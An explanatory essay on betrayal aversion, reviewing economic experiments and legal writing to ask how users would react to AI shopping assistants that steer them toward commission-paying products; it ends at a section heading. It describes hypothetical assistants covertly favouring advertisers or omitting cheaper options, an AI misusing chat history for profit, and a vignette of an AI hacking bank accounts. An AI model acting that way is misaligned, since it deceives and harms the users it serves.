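# Betrayal aversion and how users punish AI assistants that serve someone else

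## Betrayal, error and bad luck: what has to be told apart

Betrayal aversion is a greater reluctance to take a risk when another party's choice decides the outcome than when chance does, given the same odds and stakes. Economists measure it in experiments with pairs of strangers and small sums of money. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, reports such experiments in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. The idea is relevant to AI assistants because people now ask them what to buy, and a company that runs an assistant may also take money from advertisers.

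Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find a laptop, follows its recommendation and pays $200 more than necessary. This could have happened in at least three ways. The retailer may have cut the price the morning after the purchase, which nobody could have foreseen. The assistant may have misread a model number and missed a cheaper listing for the same laptop. Or the assistant may have found the cheaper listing but recommended the more expensive one because that retailer pays a commission to the vendor, the company that makes or deploys the assistant. The user loses the same amount in all three cases, but only the third would naturally be called a betrayal.

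### Why paid steering is a betrayal

Paid steering means that an assistant recommends what benefits its vendor or an advertiser when something else would serve the user better. Here the user is the truster (the person who relies on another) and the assistant is the trustee (the person or system relied on).

Psychologists often start from Elangovan and Shapiro's 1998 definition of betrayal as a voluntary breach of important expectations that both sides know about, where the breach could threaten the truster's well-being. *The Things We Do to Each Other* (Lalot, Bertram and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 1,100 accounts by people who had betrayed someone, divides this definition into four elements: a relationship, rules that govern it, positive expectations on one side, and a violation of those expectations by the other. If no trust existed beforehand, the violation is a harm but not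 a betrayal.

So much depends on what the laptop buyer expected. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites OpenAI guidance under which an assistant asked about a competitor's product declines and offers to describe its own company's similar products. A shopper would expect that reply on a manufacturer's website, but not from a general assistant they pay for every month.

The buyer in that second setting expects loyalty. Emma Barrett, a psychologist writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, distinguishes loyalty from trust. A person can trust many parties at once, but loyalty means staying committed to one of them when attractive alternatives exist, and protecting that party's interests even at one's own expense. This is hard to do for two parties with opposed interests. An assistant that serves both a buyer and a paying retailer in the same conversation faces this difficulty.

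The law has a developed version of the idea in fiduciary duty, which requires doctors, lawyers and investment advisers to act in their client's best interest. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants to extend it to conversational AI. The duty forbids self-dealing without the client's consent but, as Erickson notes, allows honest mistakes. No such duty currently binds these systems, Erickson writes, so an assistant could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge.

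The legal notion of disloyalty is wider than the everyday one in at least one respect. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats a conflict of interest as a breach of loyalty whether or not harm follows, so a vendor that takes commission from a retailer would be in breach even when that retailer was cheapest. Payment may not be necessary either. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a hypothetical assistant that picks a seller because the seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the developer trained into the assistant. Nobody took a commission, but the developer's aims still displaced the user's. A buyer might well resent this less than a paid recommendation. In the clearest case, the user relied on the assistant, expected loyalty, and lost money for someone else's gain.

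Betrayal does not require malice. Lalot and colleagues describe a distinction between intentional betrayals, which mainly aim to hurt the victim, and incidental ones, in which the betrayer pursues another goal and harms the victim as a side effect. Paid steering is incidental, because the vendor wants the commission and has nothing against the buyer. Some researchers extend the word to accidental betrayals, which the actor neither intended nor foresaw, and Lalot and colleagues' working definition allows for them. On that usage, the misread model number would also be a betrayal, and the word would no longer distinguish a mistake from paid steering.

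In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier offered a better way to grade the cases, writing that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* illustrates disappointment with an alarm clock. People who rely on one may be disappointed when it breaks, but it has not betrayed them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the philosophical literature for ignoring Baier's middle term, being let down. That term suits the laptop example rather well, because a buyer whose assistant misread a model number has some reason to feel let down, while one who misses an overnight price cut is disappointed.

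Researchers who study trust in organisations make the same distinction between competence violations and integrity violations. A competence violation is a breach that suggests a lack of skill, such as an honest mistake, while an integrity violation suggests bad motives, such as taking payment to steer advice. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) define competence-based trust as the belief that the trustee has the technical and interpersonal skills the job requires, and integrity-based trust as the belief that the trustee adheres to principles the truster finds acceptable.

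People weigh evidence about skill and honesty differently. They assume that a skilled person can have a bad day but that an unskilled one cannot produce a brilliant result, so a single success counts for a lot and a single failure for little. They also assume that dishonest people behave well when watched or when it benefits them, while honest people never cheat, so one dishonest act is enough to judge someone dishonest, but an honest act counts for little. In Kim and colleagues' example, people consider a player who hits one home run a home run hitter despite later strikeouts, and someone who embezzles once an embezzler even after years without another theft.

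A buyer who learns of the commission therefore has reason to doubt every earlier recommendation too. The same buyer would learn much less from the misread model number, at least if the trustee were human, because a person may simply have had a bad day. But software that misreads a model number once may misread it every time, and whether users would excuse a machine's mistake as they would a person's is an empirical question.

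All of this assumes that the buyer knows what happened, but the buyer usually sees only a price. Undetected paid steering looks like bad luck or a mistake and provokes no special reaction. Buyers could also make the opposite error. Kim and colleagues point to studies in which people readily believed unsubstantiated allegations of wrongdoing, so a rumour about commissions could lead buyers to suspect betrayal after an honest mistake.

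### The system and its vendor

A human adviser who takes a kickback both gives the advice and keeps the money. With an AI assistant, the user deals with the system that makes the recommendation, while the vendor that configured it collects the commission. Legal writers place the duty of loyalty on the company rather than the system. Erickson answers the objection that a mere tool cannot owe loyalty by assigning the duty to the firms that design and deploy it, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* likewise assigns developers a duty of loyalty to users.

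Laypeople sometimes assign fault to the AI system itself, although under American tort law software cannot bear any. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then removed the AI from the list and asked for a new division among the victim, the person who used the system and the company that deployed it. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of that shift is arithmetic, since scaling up the remaining shares in proportion raises all of them. But 26 of 95 verdicts moved more blame onto the victim or the user than rescaling would explain. One juror first gave 10% to the victim,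 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

In the laptop case, the victim is also the user, and others may well say that anyone spending so much should have compared prices. But the study's scenarios were all accidents, so they are closer to the case of the misread model number than to the case of the commission.

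Blaming the vendor also does not necessarily reduce blame on the system. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped security testing, blame on the user fell but blame on the AI hardly changed. If that carries over to steering, an angry customer could hold both the assistant and its vendor fully responsible.

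Interviews give a more mixed picture. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts, many of whom attributed AI's bad behaviour to people; one said that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". Banks also showed them an invented exchange, meant to depict betrayal, in which an AI reveals that it has been using a person's whole chat history to improve its own performance and profitability. Fifteen had mixed feelings, six thought the behaviour good and six thought it bad. They talked about consent and privacy, and some said the user should have known better, but nobody described it as a matter of the AI's loyalty. The exchange involved no bad advice or lost money, so it is a weak test of how people would react to a paid recommendation. Still, the responses count against assuming that every user starts out expecting loyalty.

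### Three quantities that people run together

"People hate being betrayed" can mean that they hesitate to trust, that they retaliate after a betrayal, or that they stop trusting and are slow to start again. Writers regularly cite studies of one of these as evidence for another.

Reluctance to trust shows in the choices people make before anything has gone wrong. A shopper who has never lost money to an assistant may still refuse to let one choose a laptop. The trustee can also be a product. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff studied consumers who choose safety products that offer less protection overall to eliminate a very small chance that the product itself will harm them.

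Punishment comes afterwards and covers anger, complaints, leaving, and paying to make the other side worse off. Barrett lists victims' anger at the betrayer, and sometimes at those who allowed the betrayal, as well as shame, which victims can turn into anger at their own gullibility. Lalot and colleagues sort betrayed people's responses into confronting the betrayer, cutting ties, taking revenge and forgiving. Cutting ties is hard to interpret. A user who cancels a subscription after learning of the commission may want the vendor to suffer, or may have concluded that the advice is no good. A user who had found a string of honest mistakes would also cancel for the second reason. Spending money or effort on a penalty that brings the user nothing back is much clearer evidence of a wish to punish.

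Trust falls and recovers as the truster's beliefs and willingness to act change. Kim and colleagues distinguish trusting beliefs (about the trustee's integrity or competence, for example) from trusting intentions (willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee again). They also explain why trust may drop below its starting level. People often place quite high trust in new acquaintances because they assume good faith until they see evidence against it. A violation destroys that assumption along with any trust built through experience.

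These quantities can change independently. The laptop buyer might write a furious review and keep using the assistant because nothing else is as convenient. Another buyer might say nothing and stop using it for good. Barrett mentions a third possibility, that people who depend on a relationship for something important often overlook signs of betrayal. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd called this betrayal blindness.

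### The trust game

The best-known experiments on betrayal aversion measure people's reluctance to trust before any betrayal happens. Because of how the trust game is designed, in the version Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) used at Harvard for *Trust, risk and betrayal*, they do not by themselves show that people punish a betrayer more harshly than someone who makes a mistake, or that trust takes longer to return after a betrayal.

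Two strangers play a game once, anonymously. The truster can take a sure $10 for each player or leave the decision to the trustee. The trustee can then give both players $15, or take $22 and leave the truster $8, which is less than the sure payment. Letting an assistant choose a laptop is roughly similar. Delegating can leave both the user and the vendor better off, but the vendor always has an incentive to take more at the user's expense.

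A companion game, the risky dictator game, has the same payoffs but replaces the trustee's choice with a lottery. The second player still receives money but decides nothing. In both games, the experimenters ask how likely the good outcome would have to be before the truster gave up the sure $10. This is the truster's minimum acceptable probability. If trusters demand better odds from a person than from a lottery, Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to a betrayal cost, the satisfaction trusters lose, beyond the missing money, when a trustee causes the bad outcome. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, Bohnet concludes that damages under contract law will not satisfy people who mind the betrayal itself. By the same logic, a $200 refund might satisfy the buyer affected by the misread model number but leave the buyer who paid for someone's commission still aggrieved.

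Trusters state the odds they would accept before they learn what the trustee has done, and the game ends with the payout. They cannot complain, retaliate or decide whether to deal with the same person again. To support their reading of the trust game, Bohnet and Zeckhauser cite other experiments, in which employers paid for the chance to punish workers who had accepted a good wage and then shirked. This is reasonable support, but those experiments used a different game and a different measure.

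The game also leaves out honest mistakes, such as the misread model number. A trustee who leaves the truster with $8 has chosen to do so, and the lottery has no motives, so the game only compares betrayal, such as the commission, with bad luck, such as the overnight price cut.

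## Experiments on intent and punishment, 1995 to 2011

Unlike the trust game, some experiments let the player who loses money punish the player who gained it. Researchers can then compare how people respond to the same loss when a person caused it and when chance did.

### The same loss from a person and from dice

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder can therefore punish the proposer, but only by giving up the offered money. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) found that responders accepted substantially lower offers from a random device than from a proposer who stood to gain.

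Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, credit Blount with keeping the odds of each offer the same whether a person or a device made it, so responders had no reason to think one source stingier than the other. But the comparison had some flaws. Responders who faced human proposers had to make decisions in both roles before they learned which one they would play, so they had to think like a proposer, unlike those who faced the random device. In one treatment the experimenters made the offers themselves instead of using real proposers, and some participants may have noticed.

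Falk and colleagues ran their own experiment with 112 students in Zurich. Two players start with 12 points each, and each point is worth one Swiss franc. Player A can take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then reward A or spend points to punish A, with each point spent on punishment removing three from A.

In one version, A decided how much to take or give. In the other, the experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice at B's desk to determine A's move. The odds matched the choices people had made in an earlier run of the same game, and B saw these odds in both versions. Otherwise, B might have resented dice that seemed rigged against them.

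When A chose to take the full 6 points, B removed 8.09 points from A on average, compared with 1.43 when a dice roll determined the same loss. The medians were 9 and 0, so the typical B spent half of what they had left on punishing a deliberate taker and nothing after a dice roll. Across all the possible moves, 22% of the Bs in the dice version punished A for at least one move that took points, compared with 55% when A was responsible. Falk and colleagues conclude that people respond mostly to intentions but also dislike ending up with less than the other player.

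People also consider what the other side could have done instead. In an earlier set of ultimatum games that Falk and colleagues describe, the proposer could always offer 2 points and keep 8, but the alternative changed from game to game. When the proposer could have split the points evenly, 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the only alternative was to keep all 10 points, 9% rejected it. Falk and colleagues think this is why politicians and business leaders often insist that there is no alternative. A vendor could also claim that it has no alternative to commissions, but it would have trouble defending that claim to the laptop buyer, whose assistant had already found the cheaper listing.

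### Good intentions and bad luck

Comparing a person's choice with a roll of dice leaves out the common case in which someone tries to do one thing and partly fails. The comparison also changes both the partner's intention and their control over the outcome. Charness and Levine (2004), in *The Road to Hell*, point to evidence that people are more generous towards someone who had no say in what happened, so the mild response to the dice may partly reflect sympathy for a powerless partner.

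In one experiment, students at two Californian universities played employers and workers. In one version, the employer had $14 and chose a wage of either $4 or $8. A coin flip then moved $2 from employer to worker or from worker to employer. A worker could therefore end up with $6, and the employer with $8, through either a low wage and a lucky flip or a high wage and an unlucky one. The worker could then spend $1 to take $4 from the employer, spend $1 to give the employer $4, or do nothing.

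Workers who reached $6 through a low wage and good luck punished the employer in 40% of cases. Those who reached it through a high wage and bad luck did so in 9%. Luck had almost no effect on punishment for a low wage, even though the coin could change a worker's pay by as much as the employer's decision could. Workers punished a low wage in 42% of cases after an unlucky flip and 40% after a lucky one. Luck did affect gratitude. Workers rewarded a high wage in 58% of cases after a lucky flip and 14% after an unlucky one. The published version, Charness and Levine's *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (2007), also concludes that people react strongly to intentions and more modestly to outcomes.

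*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) reported nearly the opposite result. In its game, player 1 divides $10 with player 2 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The selfish die gives player 1 everything on four faces, splits the money evenly on one face and gives it all to player 2 on the last. The second die is most likely to produce an even split and the third a generous one, but any die can produce any of the three divisions. The choice of die therefore shows what player 1 wanted, even when the roll produces a different division. Player 2 can then raise or lower player 1's earnings by up to $9.

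Of the 30 people who played the second role, 11 responded only to the division of the money, 14 responded to both the division and the choice of die, and five awarded $9 whatever happened. Nobody responded to the choice of die alone. On average, a selfish division lowered player 2's response by $4.29 compared with an even one, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47.

Blame explains only part of the $4.29. In a separate group, player 1 had to roll a single die that made all three divisions equally likely, and player 2's response was still $2.17 lower after a selfish division than after an even one, presumably to even things up. Cushman and colleagues attribute the remaining $2.12 to control, since people hold others responsible for the bad results of actions they partly controlled, even when they meant well. The law can be even harsher about accidental results. In Massachusetts,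 the researchers write, a man who shoots to kill and misses can expect roughly five to ten years in prison, whereas one who means only to frighten his victim but kills him by accident faces a mandatory life sentence.

Unlike the trust game, this experiment includes honest mistakes. The overnight price cut resembles the forced roll, the misread model number resembles a well-meant choice of die that lands badly, and the commission resembles a selfish choice that lands as intended. Cushman and colleagues' estimates imply penalties in a ratio of roughly two to four to six. This is only a loose guide, partly because nobody profits at the buyer's expense from a price cut, so there may be no unequal gain to correct. But it does suggest users would penalise an honest mistake more than bad luck and less than paid steering.

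Cushman and colleagues offer two conjectures about why people punish accidents. First, punishment may teach people to be more careful, which is only possible if they had some control over the outcome. Second, people who judge by results are harder to fool than people who judge by apparent intentions, because intentions are easy to fake. Neither reason applies to strangers who play once and cannot deceive each other, so the researchers suppose that people bring habits from daily life into the laboratory. The second conjecture seems particularly relevant when a vendor says that a profitable recommendation was a bug.

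These two studies disagree about how much intentions matter, and the reason is not obvious. Cushman and colleagues asked people to commit in advance to a response for every combination of die and result. Charness and Levine distrust that method because it may prompt people to give the answers they think the experimenter wants. But Falk and colleagues also used it and found that intentions mattered a great deal. The stakes differed too, since an unlucky roll could leave player 2 with nothing from the $10, while even the unluckiest worker received $2.

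The cost of punishing may matter more. Cushman and colleagues let player 2 punish for free, and they carried out the chosen punishment in only one game in ten. In both experiments where retaliation cost money, people mostly reserved it for intentional harm. This difference could arise because people punish less selectively when punishing is free. However, Cushman and colleagues see no obvious reason why a cost should change the balance between intentions and outcomes, and none of these experiments varied the cost to test this.

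People may also weigh intentions differently depending on how they can respond. In *To Punish or to Leave*, researchers adapted the dice game so that some players could fine their partner while others could only decide whether to play with the same partner again. They predicted that fines would depend on both intentions and results, but that the decision to stay or leave would depend on intentions alone, because a person's intentions are a better guide to their future behaviour than one accident. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* reports a similar pattern in a game where players contribute to a common fund. People gave more weight to actual contributions when imposing fines, and to intended contributions when deciding whether to exclude someone. If users treat AI assistants the same way, an honest mistake might lead to complaints and refund demands,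 while proof of a commission would be more likely to make them leave.

### When the culprit had a duty to protect

These experiments show that people punish deliberate unkindness from strangers. Such unkindness is part of betrayal, but betrayal in the sense that requires prior trust also involves a broken expectation, which was absent here. Player A in Zurich had promised nothing, and player B had not chosen to rely on A.

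In a 2003 study, Koehler and Gershoff surveyed people about crimes and product failures in which a protector causes harm. Bohnet and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same material consequences, and punished the betrayals more heavily. They attribute the difference to a betrayal cost, since an intentional betrayal violates a duty or breaks a promise.

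The punishments in the survey were hypothetical. Nobody had lost anything, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing a severe punishment over a lenient one. Such judgments are at least consistent. *The Outrage Heuristic* (Sunstein, 2025) finds that the outrage people express about personal injury cases closely predicts how severely they want to punish, and that the ratings of one group of six or twelve people predict those of other groups. But these judgments measure what people think a wrongdoer deserves, and many people with strong opinions about that would not pay to act on them. In Charness and Levine's game, workers who received the low wage declined to spend even a dollar on punishment in more than half of cases.

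Koehler and Gershoff studied betrayals of duty, but the punishments were hypothetical. Falk and colleagues, like Charness and Levine, studied punishments that cost real money, but the wrongdoers had no particular duty to their victims. The experiments on shirking workers that Bohnet and Zeckhauser cite come closer to combining a betrayal of duty with a punishment that costs real money.

### Smoke alarms that start fires

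Koehler and Gershoff's work on safety products concerns reluctance rather than punishment. Their 2011 paper, which expands on their earlier work, includes a choice between two apartments with different smoke alarms. *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), a post on the physician's blog The Skeptical OB, quotes the scenario at length. If a fire starts at night from the usual causes, a person has a 2% chance of dying in the first apartment and a 1% chance in the second. But the second alarm's wiring sometimes starts fires, which adds 0.01% to the risk.

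Most participants chose the first apartment. Out of 10,000 people exposed to each risk, the first alarm would leave 200 dead and the second 101, of whom one would die because of the alarm. Participants accepted about a hundred other deaths to avoid that one. In a choice between two cars, most participants also avoided the one whose air bag was more likely to save a life in a serious crash but had a tiny chance of killing someone, according to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*.

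A smoke alarm whose wiring starts a fire can feel like a betrayal, whereas a broken alarm clock is only a disappointment. The smoke alarm causes the very harm that people bought it to prevent. Few people can test an alarm's wiring or a vaccine's ingredients themselves, so they depend on the companies that make these products and the agencies that approve them. Koehler and Gershoff argue that even the possibility of such a betrayal threatens the social order that lets people trust safety equipment at all, and that this provokes a visceral reaction. On this account, the object sets off a feeling that concerns an arrangement between people.

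Some of these choices may reflect distrust of the numbers rather than a special dislike of betrayal. A person who learns that an alarm's wiring can start fires may conclude that the manufacturer is careless, stop believing the 1% figure, and choose the other apartment for that reason.

If emotion drives the choice, anything that calms the emotion should make people choose more safely. Koehler and Gershoff tested this in five studies. In the first, they changed the betrayal from something the product did to something it failed to do, and more people chose the safer option. The effect also weakened when the researchers introduced positive imagery or showed the risks visually, and when participants chose for someone else. ABA Journal reports that in the last study, people who scored higher on intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer product, which fits the emotional account.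 However, the paper's abstract lists an intuitive thinking style among the factors that reduced the effect.

An AI assistant can steer a buyer toward an expensive laptop by praising it or by leaving a cheaper one off the list. The buyer loses the same $200 either way, but the omission would be harder to detect and, if users react as these participants did, would bother them less.

The result about choosing for others complicates the best-known application of this research, vaccination. The Skeptical OB, whose author thinks vaccine refusal is a serious mistake, uses betrayal aversion to explain why some parents prefer the larger risk of a disease to the tiny risk of an injury from the vaccine. But a parent who decides about a child's vaccine is choosing for someone else, which made people less averse to betrayal in the experiment. That finding may not apply to parents, though, because it concerns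 choices for other people in general, and parents may feel a child's injury as their own, or more keenly.

### Is it a mistake to avoid betrayal?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats betrayal aversion as a moral heuristic, a simple rule that works well in most situations and fails in others. Avoiding and punishing betrayers makes sense among people, because someone who has cheated once may cheat again and punishment may deter others. A smoke alarm has no character to judge and cannot be deterred, so a person who applies the rule to it only ends up in more danger. Sunstein (2005) argues in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* that people can recognise such errors without taking sides on any contentious moral question. The alarms are a good example because most moral theories would count 200 deaths as worse than 101.

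Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accept that people use moral heuristics but deny that people who avoid products that might betray them are necessarily making a mistake. In 2011 they argued more fully that a betrayal causes harm that death rates leave out, including the emotional toll and the damage to the social order. In their view, a rational person may think that preventing this harm is "worth trading for a small increased risk of death".

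The principle seems right, but it fits their own example poorly. The first alarm doubles the risk of death, which is not a small increase, and choosing it would be justified only if one death by betrayal were about as bad as a hundred ordinary ones. The argument about the social order is also hard to reconcile with the experiments, because someone who had weighed the damage to public trust should not change their mind when the researchers add a pleasant picture.

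The emotional toll is a stronger argument. If people expect to feel terrible about a betrayal, it is reasonable for them to give up something to avoid that feeling. This would also explain why the effect weakens when they choose for others, whose feelings they would not have to live with. Even so, Koehler and Gershoff write that strong emotions may lead people to take unwise risks, and HealthDay's *Emotions May Sidetrack Use of Safety Devices* (2011) quotes them as saying that people should not reject imperfect devices outright.

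Sunstein's objection to choosing the worse smoke alarm is weaker against a user who refuses an assistant that takes commissions, even if the assistant finds better deals, on average, than the user would find alone. The refusal may do some good because a vendor, unlike an alarm, can respond to losing customers by giving up the commissions. The user may also be acting out of caution, since users usually don't know how often an assistant steers them, whereas participants in the alarm study knew the exact odds of betrayal.

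## Putting a number on betrayal, 2004 to 2008

People may refuse to rely on a stranger because they expect, perhaps correctly, to be cheated. To separate this expectation from betrayal aversion, Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants what odds they would need to trust a stranger, instead of whether they would trust one.

### One choice in three versions

Other researchers had compared trust with gambling, with mixed results. But they usually measured attitudes to risk with lotteries that affected nobody else and had different payoffs from the trust game. Bohnet and Zeckhauser kept the decider's payoffs the same in three treatments. The decider could take a sure $10 or choose a risky option that paid either $15 or $8.

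Two of the treatments were the trust game and the risky dictator game. The third was a lottery with no second player. In both the lottery and the risky dictator game, the experimenters drew a marble from an urn to determine the result.

The risky dictator game controls for the possibility that people care what the other player gets. A generous decider might gamble more readily, since the other player gains whichever marble comes up. A decider who hates to come out behind might gamble less readily, since a bad draw leaves them with $8 and the other player with $22. Either feeling could affect a decision to trust, though neither is related to betrayal. Both should affect the risky dictator game and the trust game equally, because the two games pay both players the same amounts.

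A decider who cared only about average winnings would take the gamble whenever the chance p of getting $15 was better than 2/7, or about 0.286, the value at which 15p + 8(1 − p) equals 10. After classroom trials, Bohnet and Zeckhauser chose the payoffs so that roughly this share of trustees would choose the even split. Nine of the 31 trustees did, so the experimenters put 29 winning marbles among the 100 in the urn. Trusting was therefore close to a break-even bet for the truster, but it was a clear gain for the pair, who had $30 between them if the truster took the chance, however the trustee divided it, and $20 otherwise.

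### Why honest answers pay

The experimenters did not tell the deciders the odds. Each decider wrote down a minimum acceptable probability (MAP). In the two lottery treatments, the true probability was in a sealed envelope taped to the blackboard. In the trust game, it was the share of trustees in the session who had chosen the even split, which the experimenters counted after everyone had answered. Deciders whose MAP was higher than the true probability got $10. The others took the chance, which in the trust game meant receiving whatever their own trustee had chosen.

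Suppose a woman would accept any chance of 0.40 or better. If she writes 0.60 to be safe and the envelope contains 0.50, she gets $10 and misses a gamble she would have preferred. If she writes 0.20 and the envelope contains 0.30, she has to take a gamble she does not want. Her answer cannot change the number in the envelope, so she gains nothing by misstating her cutoff. Bohnet and Zeckhauser compare her to a shopper who states the most she would pay for something, knowing she will buy it at the market price if that is lower.

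In theory, this also keeps the truster's opinion of other people from affecting the answer. Two people who value the possible outcomes equally should write the same MAP, even if one thinks most strangers are honest and the other thinks most are dishonest.

The question is hard, though. Deciders had to pass a quiz before continuing, and in each session one to three of them failed on their first try. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also concede that the case for honesty is theoretical, and that people might behave differently if they simply chose between the $10 and the gamble.

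### From a gap to a cost

| Treatment | Who or what decides | Deciders | Mean MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with no second player | Urn | 25 | 0.37 |
| Risky dictator game | Urn | 29 | 0.32 |
| Trust game | Trustee | 31 | 0.54 |

Trusters required much better odds to rely on a person than deciders required to rely on a draw from an urn. The most common answer was 0.75 in the trust game and 0.29 in both lottery treatments, where many deciders had presumably worked out the break-even point. The two lottery treatments did not differ significantly, so the second player's payoff made little difference on average. That payoff may have mattered to some people, since 28% of deciders in the risky dictator game accepted odds below break-even, perhaps to benefit the other player.

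In their 2008 paper, Bohnet and colleagues set out how a betrayal cost would produce such a gap. Let the good outcome be worth 1 to the decider, the bad outcome 0, and the sure payment s, somewhere in between. In the risky dictator game, a chance p of the good outcome is then worth p, so the decider is indifferent when p equals s, and the MAP is simply s. In the trust game, the bad outcome is also a betrayal, which makes it worth −b instead of 0. The truster's MAP is the probability at which the gamble and the sure payment are equally attractive:

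MAP × 1 + (1 − MAP) × (−b) = s

Solving for the MAP gives (s + b)/(1 + b). Solving for the betrayal cost gives:

b = (MAP − s)/(1 − MAP) = (0.54 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.48

The betrayal itself therefore lowers the truster's satisfaction by about 48% of the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. If satisfaction is proportional to money, this is roughly $3.35 out of $7. A truster who receives $8 from a disloyal trustee feels about as badly off as someone who receives $4.65 from an urn. The betrayal hurts more than the missing money, because the truster is only $2 poorer than if they had played safe. Proportionality seems a reasonable assumption here, because it implies a MAP of 0.286 in the risky dictator game, close to the actual average of 0.32.

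Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that betrayal costs may partly explain why the law treats intentional and accidental wrongs differently. The parties to a contract can agree to exclude liability for accidents, but not for intentional harm.

The $3.35 is a net figure, since trusters may also enjoy having their trust rewarded. If they do, the cost of a betrayal must be higher to produce the same gap. For example, if that pleasure were worth a tenth of the difference between the good and bad outcomes, b would be about 0.60, or $4.17.

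The figure also comes from averages, and the formula is very sensitive to high answers. A truster who gave the most common answer, 0.75, and would have accepted 0.32 from an urn has a betrayal cost of 1.72, or about $12. A truster who insists on certainty has no finite betrayal cost. Bohnet told Harvard Magazine that many participants in the Persian Gulf region insisted on certainty.

The experiment also cannot show which trusters are averse to betrayal, because nobody played more than one version. In pilot studies, people who played several versions had stuck close to their first answer. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (2015) reports a later test in which each participant played both games. About 45% demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery, 32% did the opposite, and the rest treated the two alike. Average betrayal aversion can therefore be positive even when a large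 minority would rather rely on a person.

### Six countries

The 2008 study added 688 students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey to the 145 Americans from the first experiment, for a total of 833. The researchers scaled payments to a student research assistant's hourly wage in each country to keep the stakes comparable. They had the instructions translated, then translated back into English to check them, except in Switzerland, where the sessions were in English.

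The last column below applies the formula for b to each country's averages.

| Country | MAP, trust game | MAP, risky dictator game | Gap | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
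| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

In every country, trusters wanted better odds than deciders in the risky dictator game. The overall gap of 0.15 hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for country, gender, age, wealth and whether a student was majoring in economics. The gap was almost the same for women (0.14) and men (0.15), although women wanted better odds than men in all three treatments.

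In China and Brazil the gap was not statistically significant, and in Switzerland it was significant only at the 10% level in the simplest test. Chinese and Brazilian students may still mind betrayal. Only 21 people in China stated a MAP in each of the two games, and the spread of their answers implies a margin of error of about ±0.15, so the true gap there could be zero or as large as the American one.

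Surveys consistently find that Brazilians are among the least trusting people in the world, yet the Brazilian students had the smallest betrayal aversion of the six groups. Bohnet and colleagues point out that people may distrust others because they expect dishonesty, which surveys measure but a MAP is designed to exclude.

Oman's gap is only slightly larger than the American one, but its betrayal cost, b, is nearly twice as high, because the same difference in odds implies a higher cost when the truster already wants near certainty. Omani students were also unusually cautious with the urn. Their MAP of 0.47 in the risky dictator game is so far above break-even that their satisfaction cannot have been proportional to money, so converting their b into dollars would be misleading. In one statistical test, Omanis were more averse to betrayal than the whole sample, but in another, none of the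 other five countries differed significantly from the United States.

Bohnet explains the region's results in terms of humiliation. A government minister from the Gulf told a class Bohnet was teaching that "We never trust", and another said they could not dare to, because they might lose face. This may not explain the results of the experiment, because nobody in it would ever learn whose trust had been abused.

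The American figure in the table comes from the same 145 people as before, so it is not a second confirmation. *Status and distrust* (Hong and Bohnet, 2007) used the same payoffs with a separate Boston sample and found a much smaller gap. It had 168 deciders, about twice as many as the first experiment, and their average MAP was 0.46 in the trust game and 0.39 in the risky dictator game. The gap of 0.07 implies a betrayal cost of 0.13, or about 90 cents, but its margin of error is roughly 0.08, so this sample alone does not rule out a gap of zero. Unlike in the earlier design, players knew whether their counterpart was a man or a woman, but this had no significant effect on their answers.

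Hong and Bohnet were mainly interested in social status. White men's MAP rose from 0.31 with the urn to 0.44 with a trustee, while minority women's fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.54. They concluded that high-status groups dislike being at another person's mercy, whereas low-status groups worry more about ending up with less than the other player. If so, a promise of compensation would reassure low-status groups more than high-status ones. But in the earlier Boston experiment, the gap between urn and trustee was about as large for women as for men, and nonwhite women's average MAP rose from 0.52 to 0.74. Some of these groups had ten people or fewer, so the pattern may well be noise.

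### Other explanations for the gap

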